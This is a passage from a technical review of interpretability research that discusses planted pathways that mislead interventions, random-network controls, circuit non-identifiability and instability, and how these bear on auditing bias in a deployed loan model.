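where x is the input to an MLP block and u is a fixed direction. The researchers set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore inactive in every normal run and doesn't affect the model's answers. If an intervention pushes x far enough along u, the unit switches on and can change the answer. By repeating the intervention with the unit disabled, the researchers could tell whether its success had depended on the unit.

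Some pathways used new units like this one, and others drove existing neurons outside their normal range. The hardest to detect was an "in-range" pathway that spread its signal over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

Many studies optimise their interventions. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains a direction in the residual stream so that swapping the value along it between two prompts also swaps the answer. The training rewards the expected answer regardless of which pathway produces it. The table shows the share of successful interventions in which a planted pathway supplied more than half of the final preference for the answer. "Visible" pathways are the three types that produce unusual activity in single units.

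| Model | Pronouns, visible | Pronouns, in-range | Verbs, visible | Verbs, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0–7% | 7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

An obvious check is whether the altered activation is unusually far from the model's normal ones. On pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than guessing, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, because the misleading successes were closer to normal activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one.

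Their own detector examines later layers instead. It forces each neuron there back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. It reached AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 on visible pathways. The test's design partly guarantees these high scores, because a new unit's normal range is zero, so the detector switches it off just as the researchers did to label the successes. On in-range pathways, the AUC was only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations of neurons reached 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these settings, but 0.48 for Qwen on pronouns.

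Changing the optimisation can also help. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised unusual activations in later layers during the search. On pronouns, the share of successes that relied on visible pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

These experiments show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens in practice. In unmodified models, the detector flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, and none of those that swapped in a whole activation from another prompt. This is mildly reassuring for earlier studies that used ordinary activation patching. But at the same threshold, the detector caught at most 2.6% of misleading successes that worked through in-range pathways, and it covers only MLP neurons at the final token.

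The main warning sign came from Qwen. When the researchers barred the search from using the direction it normally finds and the strongest component of the activations, 49 of the search's 154 successes on verbs depended on unusual activity. Without a planted pathway to switch off, the researchers can't confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism.

### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the scenes. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

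The equivalent experiment for language models uses BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Some components of the activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

The correlations come from the same mistake as the salmon result, and a standard correction would probably remove them. The probe, however, succeeds because even a random network turns different words into different activations, so the probe can learn which patterns come from words like "awful". The text already contained the information about sentiment, and the network could pass it on without having learned anything.

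Attribution maps can have the same problem. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in the upper layers of an image classifier, and the maps from several methods hardly changed. One method was a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods that Tan and colleagues used to trace errors in mathematics. Tan and colleagues' version is different and may not have this flaw, but the result is a good reason to check. Attribution patching could also produce a ranking in an untrained language model, because the two prompts in a contrast pair would still give slightly different logits.

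*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network. Let T be the score of the original explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05. About one random network in 20 could still pass at a threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't eliminate false discoveries.

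With 100 random copies, the test changed several conclusions. Probes for sentiment beat guessing in every layer of trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, but the probes give no good evidence that training added any beyond what random layers would pass on.

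The test can also support a finding, as it did for the locations of places in Pythia 160M. The researchers randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, but the figure fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that the trained layers add some geographical information.

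This test is easy to pass because a random network is a weak alternative. A circuit that only outputs the chosen option letter would probably pass, since a random network can't answer the question, but it wouldn't explain why the model preferred that option. Several incompatible circuits could also pass if they all fit the trained model equally well.

Other comparisons are more specific. Researchers can randomise a single block to test whether a result depends on what that block learned. They can also rotate the residual stream at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model. Several of these controls need at most one extra forward pass, so they are practical for large models too.

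### Controls for a deployed model

Suppose a bank suspects that its loan model treats applicants differently by ethnicity. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the bank can't check a proposed circuit against it. Even with access only to the model's decisions, the bank can test whether ethnicity affects them by changing the ethnicity indicated in applications and comparing the effect with that of equally large edits to an unrelated factor.

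With access to the weights, the bank could run a positive control by training a copy of the model to favour applicants from one arbitrarily chosen street, with an effect about as large as the suspected bias. Analysts who don't know about the street would then examine the copy with the methods used on the original. If they missed the street, their failure to find a bias in the original would be weak evidence that it has none. Finding the street would support the methods, but a shortcut learned in brief extra training may be easier to detect than a bias from pretraining. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), results on planted behaviours vary with how researchers train the model and may not carry over to natural ones.

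As a negative control, the bank could keep the model and randomise the comparison. Within each pair of applications, it would choose at random which one counts as having the factor, then average the signed attribution scores. Real effects should mostly cancel out, so the remaining scores would show how large a score noise can produce. Randomising the whole model would be a weaker control, since a random network doesn't make meaningful loan decisions. The bank could also use pairs with different first names from the same ethnic group. A head that scores as highly on these pairs as on the original ones probably responds to names in general.

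If an edit to the model appears to remove the bias, the bank could check the edit with Liu and Chen's detector, which needs only ordinary applications and the model's activations on them. A high score would suggest that the edit works through activity that doesn't occur in normal decisions. A low score would be weaker evidence that the edit works through normal activity, because each neuron could be within its normal range while the combination is unnatural.

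## Different analyses of one behaviour give different circuits

A circuit can clearly outperform circuits from randomised networks and still be only one of several incompatible explanations that fit the evidence equally well. This problem is called non-identifiability. For example, if a bank's analysts traced a bias in loan decisions to six attention heads, another team might trace it to six different heads in the same model, and both circuits might pass every test.

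*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of disagreement between circuits. Underspecification means there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. For example, many probes can fit the same few hundred activations and then give different results on new ones. Overdetermination means the model has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. Allowing only simple explanations, such as linear probes, reduces underspecification. It doesn't solve overdetermination, because the competing explanations can be equally simple. Telling them apart takes more varied interventions.

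### Two pathways that each suffice

The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny model. The input is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, both copy it. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Input | Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
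| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing either component alone does not change the output, so a researcher who tests one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A faithfulness test cannot single out one circuit, because {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but does not decide between {A} and {B}. No general preference can decide between them, because swapping the two components leaves the model unchanged.

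In the last row of the table, the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1. The output becomes 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. A circuit containing only A also wrongly predicts 0 when the researcher sets B to 1 instead. Only {A, B} predicts every result. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

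The same problem arises when the output is graded, as it usually is in real networks. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s starts at −3 and each pathway adds 6. The output is 0.047 with neither pathway, 0.953 with one and 0.9999 with both. Each pathway therefore appears to account for only about 5% of the effect when it alone is removed. A gradient taken with both pathways active would be close to zero, so it would also miss each pathway's contribution.

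*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares this to two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. If one rock arrives first, the other is only a backup, a situation philosophers call preemption. Backup heads in language models work this way, and researchers can find them by removing the heads they already know about and searching again. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because removing one component at a time reveals none of them. Mueller recommends testing sets of components, and injecting activations into components that are normally inactive, as in the last row of the table. As of 2024, however, nobody had confirmed a case of simultaneous causes in a large language model. Components usually add to each other's effects, so each one can be detected.

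*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is animate, searches for backup circuits. The researchers took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, removed its edges and ran EAP-IG again on the rest of the network. They found no strong, compact backup. In the tiny model, this check would have found B after a search that found only A, but it can still miss a backup that is spread thinly over many edges.

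### Counting the explanations that fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to list every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each circuit could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in 536 ways on average. Preferring sparse circuits did not single out one explanation. Across many such networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once.

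XOR, though, has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, so matching it rules out few circuits. A language model's circuit has to match behaviour on many different prompts, which rules out more, but a language model also contains far more candidate circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters. Having several good circuits may be harmless if they are only used to predict a behaviour, but uniqueness matters more when the goal is to remove a bias. If A and B each carry the bias, a team could find the perfectly faithful circuit {A}, disable it and see no improvement because B still carries the bias.

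Pretrained language models can also have several sufficient groups of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the correct answer is Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about who the main character is, which often changed the answer to Simba. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never changed an answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

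This was more common when the model was less confident. It happened in 13 of 15 cases with a small logit difference, compared with 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. The pattern may come from arithmetic rather than redundant pathways. The neurons' effects are roughly additive, so if the whole group moves the logits more than twice as far as necessary, each half can move them far enough on its own.

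### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

Circuits can also differ because the scores behind them are noisy. In their later variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues used exact patching to measure the effects of edges in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

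Averaging reduces this noise. Over 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. Selecting edges is a bigger problem because a circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out. If many edges have similar scores near the cutoff, small errors can move a lot of them across it.

To measure this, the researchers resampled their data 100 times and extracted a new circuit each time. They used three standard tasks with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The average for resampled data was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.790 with freshly generated data and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The gap between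 resampled and fresh data is odd because resampling is supposed to imitate drawing fresh data.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a task that requires naming a later year than the one in the prompt, two changes to the EAP-IG settings produced a ten-edge circuit in the tuned Llama model. It shared three edges with the 28-edge reference circuit, giving an index of 0.086. On the indirect object task, where the model has to choose the right name, the index fell to 0.071, or one shared edge. But the circuits for the indirect object task had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because they don't reproduce the behaviour, their differences are weak evidence that many good circuits exist.

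Méloux and colleagues note that such instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. More data or better estimates might remove some of the instability, but true non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data from the same kind of experiment.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits necessarily mean different computations. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as writing D after "A B C D … A B C". The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a control condition mixed the bands. They extracted circuits with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Five Pythia models, five conditions and three independent datasets gave 75 circuits.

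The circuits looked specialised. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. In Pythia 1.4B, only 15% of all the edges found appeared in every condition.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one band, then measured accuracy on that band and on the others.

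| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on own band | Accuracy gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

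The supposedly specialised edges helped the other bands almost as much as their own. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions recovered practically all of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from a prompt in another band. The four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, as they did when both prompts came from the same band. Pythia 70M did so only 47% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. The researchers call this misleading appearance of specialisation "phantom specialisation". A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that edges from one band worked well on the others.

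As a positive control for these tests, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.211, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This supports the main result, but attention heads and MLP blocks are very different routes, and the tests might miss a subtler difference, such as using the same edge at different positions in the prompt.

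The study also shows that a coarse evaluation can make a circuit look better than it is. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit uses at least one of them. When Makou and colleagues evaluated the edges common to all conditions this way, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected edges. Kim and colleagues kept whole attention heads in their syllogism circuit, so its sufficiency could partly come from connections that play no role in their explanation.

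### Thousands of defensible analyses

Makou and colleagues varied the input and kept the method fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) mainly varied the method, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. It combined different choices of discovery objective, ablation type, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed, for a total of 15,840 combinations. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance.

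Mahale's motive is the EU's AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system" and will give people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. If a provider bases its account on a circuit, a second competent analyst should be able to reach a compatible account. To make accounts comparable, a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour lies and how large the circuit is, such as "early layers, distributed".

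Only 7,561 combinations produced a claim, because in the rest no circuit met the threshold. If n꜀ of the N analyses yield claim c, the share of pairs with different claims is

F = 1 − Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

| Comparison | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Size removed from the claim | 57.3% |
| Size removed from the claim, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |

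The two most common claims were that the behaviour is in early layers (41% of the analyses) and that it is in late layers (28%). Both could be true, although Mahale calls them contradictory. The early-layer claim describes large circuits and the late-layer claim describes small ones, so the small circuits could be a few important late edges of a larger circuit that lies mostly in the early layers.

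Differences in size also explain much of the low overlap between circuits, whose median Jaccard index was only 0.04. Of the circuits, 2,492 had 10 edges and 2,067 had 10,000, so about 18% of all pairs compared one of each. The index for such a pair can't exceed 0.001, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one. The figure of 27.1% is therefore a better measure of disagreement about location than 73.2%, though it is still high for evidence that a regulator might rely on.

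In Mahale's comparison of equal-sized circuits, however, the claims differed in 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42.3% of pairs of random ones, so the discovered circuits do carry information. Without controlling for size, the claims differed more often for discovered circuits (73.2%) than for random ones (67.7%), because random circuits of 1,000 or more edges touch every component and all produce the same claim.

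The link to the law is also less direct than it might seem from the percentages. The Act doesn't mention circuits, and the program that turns them into claims is Mahale's own. A provider could describe a system's general logic without naming any layers, so the result matters mainly for providers who want to offer circuits as evidence.

### Why the two studies disagree

Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits do the same work. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated, and presents this as an answer to them. Mahale's evidence is whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right, which they did on 60.3% of prompts. Some of this agreement is chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

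κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.015, which implies a chance agreement of 59.7%. The circuits therefore agreed hardly more than independent ones would.

Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models. These circuits were 88–96% accurate, and circuits with those accuracies would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their mistakes were independent. (At 88%, for instance, 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79.) Their mistakes may therefore be as uncorrelated as those in Mahale's study, although the agreement rates look very different. The case for a shared computation has to rest on the transfer tests and the swapped activations, which are much better evidence.

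A kappa near zero doesn't show that two circuits use different mechanisms either. Mahale's smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, so they hardly performed the task and reveal little about how the model does it. The largest were about 95% accurate, so kappa depended on a few mistakes. Two circuits could share a mechanism but fail on different borderline prompts because they lack different minor edges.

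The rules for selecting circuits probably matter too. Makou and colleagues used a single method and chose circuits that reproduced the model's output well. In Mahale's study, 52% of the claims came from analyses that used comprehensiveness, which usually measures the damage from removing a circuit. Removing a circuit can cause damage even if that circuit can't do the task alone.

The tasks may also differ in how many mechanisms they involve. Continuing a repeated sequence requires one simple rule. For the indirect object task, Makou and colleagues cite evidence that different prompt templates lead to systematically different circuits. GPT-2 small also has backup heads for this task, so some of the variation Mahale reports may reflect real alternative mechanisms in the model.

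The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the choice of circuits and measures. One could test this directly by applying the transfer and swapping tests to those of Mahale's equal-sized circuits that perform the task well. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia 160M, one of the models that Makou and colleagues used, but had not yet run it.

### From simple tasks to biases

None of the three studies examined a bias. Their tasks have clear correct answers and mostly use fixed templates, and their largest model has 1.4 billion parameters. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to carry over to an 8-billion-parameter model that favours some loan applicants.

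Bias circuits are probably less stable than other circuits. Many biases have small effects, which are harder to distinguish from noise, and researchers disagree more about how to measure them. Small changes in wording replaced many of the top edges in circuits for demographic bias. Biases may also be strongest when a model's answer is uncertain, which is when Yavuz found the most alternative groups of neurons.

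The circuits for low and high anchoring numbers may differ no more than two circuits for the same number would. They shared 66–71% of their edges, or a Jaccard index of about 0.49 to 0.55. In the variance analysis, resampling the data for a single task gave an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

Evidence for a bias is safer when it doesn't depend on the exact list of edges. If patching a few heads reliably removes a user's influence on new questions, those heads matter, even if patching another group would have worked as well. Showing that they are *the* mechanism requires the stronger tests.

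### Making the results more reliable

The easiest remedy is to resample the prompts and extract the circuit again. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8. Two circuits of equal size score 0.8 when they share about 89% of their edges. The index treats all edges alike, so a circuit could fall below the threshold because of unimportant edges even if its main ones never change.

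With slower methods, 100 repetitions are unrealistic. Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or almost 10 each. They recommend running at least three independent extractions, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. This would remove much of the noise, but if the model has two alternative pathways that extractions find about equally often, this rule could discard parts of both.

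Before claiming that a model uses different mechanisms in two conditions, researchers should also test each condition's circuit on the other condition, keeping only the selected edges. To study bias in loan decisions, they could extract one circuit from applications that suggest ethnicity through the applicant's name and another from applications that state it directly. If each circuit worked as well on the other set as on its own, a difference in edges would be poor evidence for two mechanisms.

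Disabling random components is not always a sufficient control. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in Qwen3 0.6B to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the correct answer fell by 27%, while disabling random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so the neurons supplied a nearly constant signal and apparently no information about the particular city. Researchers who disable heads to remove a bias could likewise mistake a constant signal for information about the suspected factor. They can check by replacing the heads' activations with those from similar prompts that differ in that factor.

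If several circuits still fit after these tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. In the model with two pathways, a faithfulness test shows that either pathway is sufficient. Testing on a subset of the questions can't narrow the list, because any circuit that answers the full set correctly also answers the subset correctly.

Mahale proposes a similar rule for regulatory filings. A provider would list the defensible settings, run the analysis under all of them and report the share of analyses that support the most common claim. In the GPT-2 study this share was 41%, while Mahale's loosest standard requires 80%. The rule spares regulators from having to decide which settings are correct. But a provider could raise the share by listing fewer settings or making the claim vaguer. Analyses can also agree on an uninformative claim. All of Mahale's circuits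 with 5,000 or more edges produced the same claim, and so did random circuits of that size. The reported share therefore means little without the same figure for random circuits.
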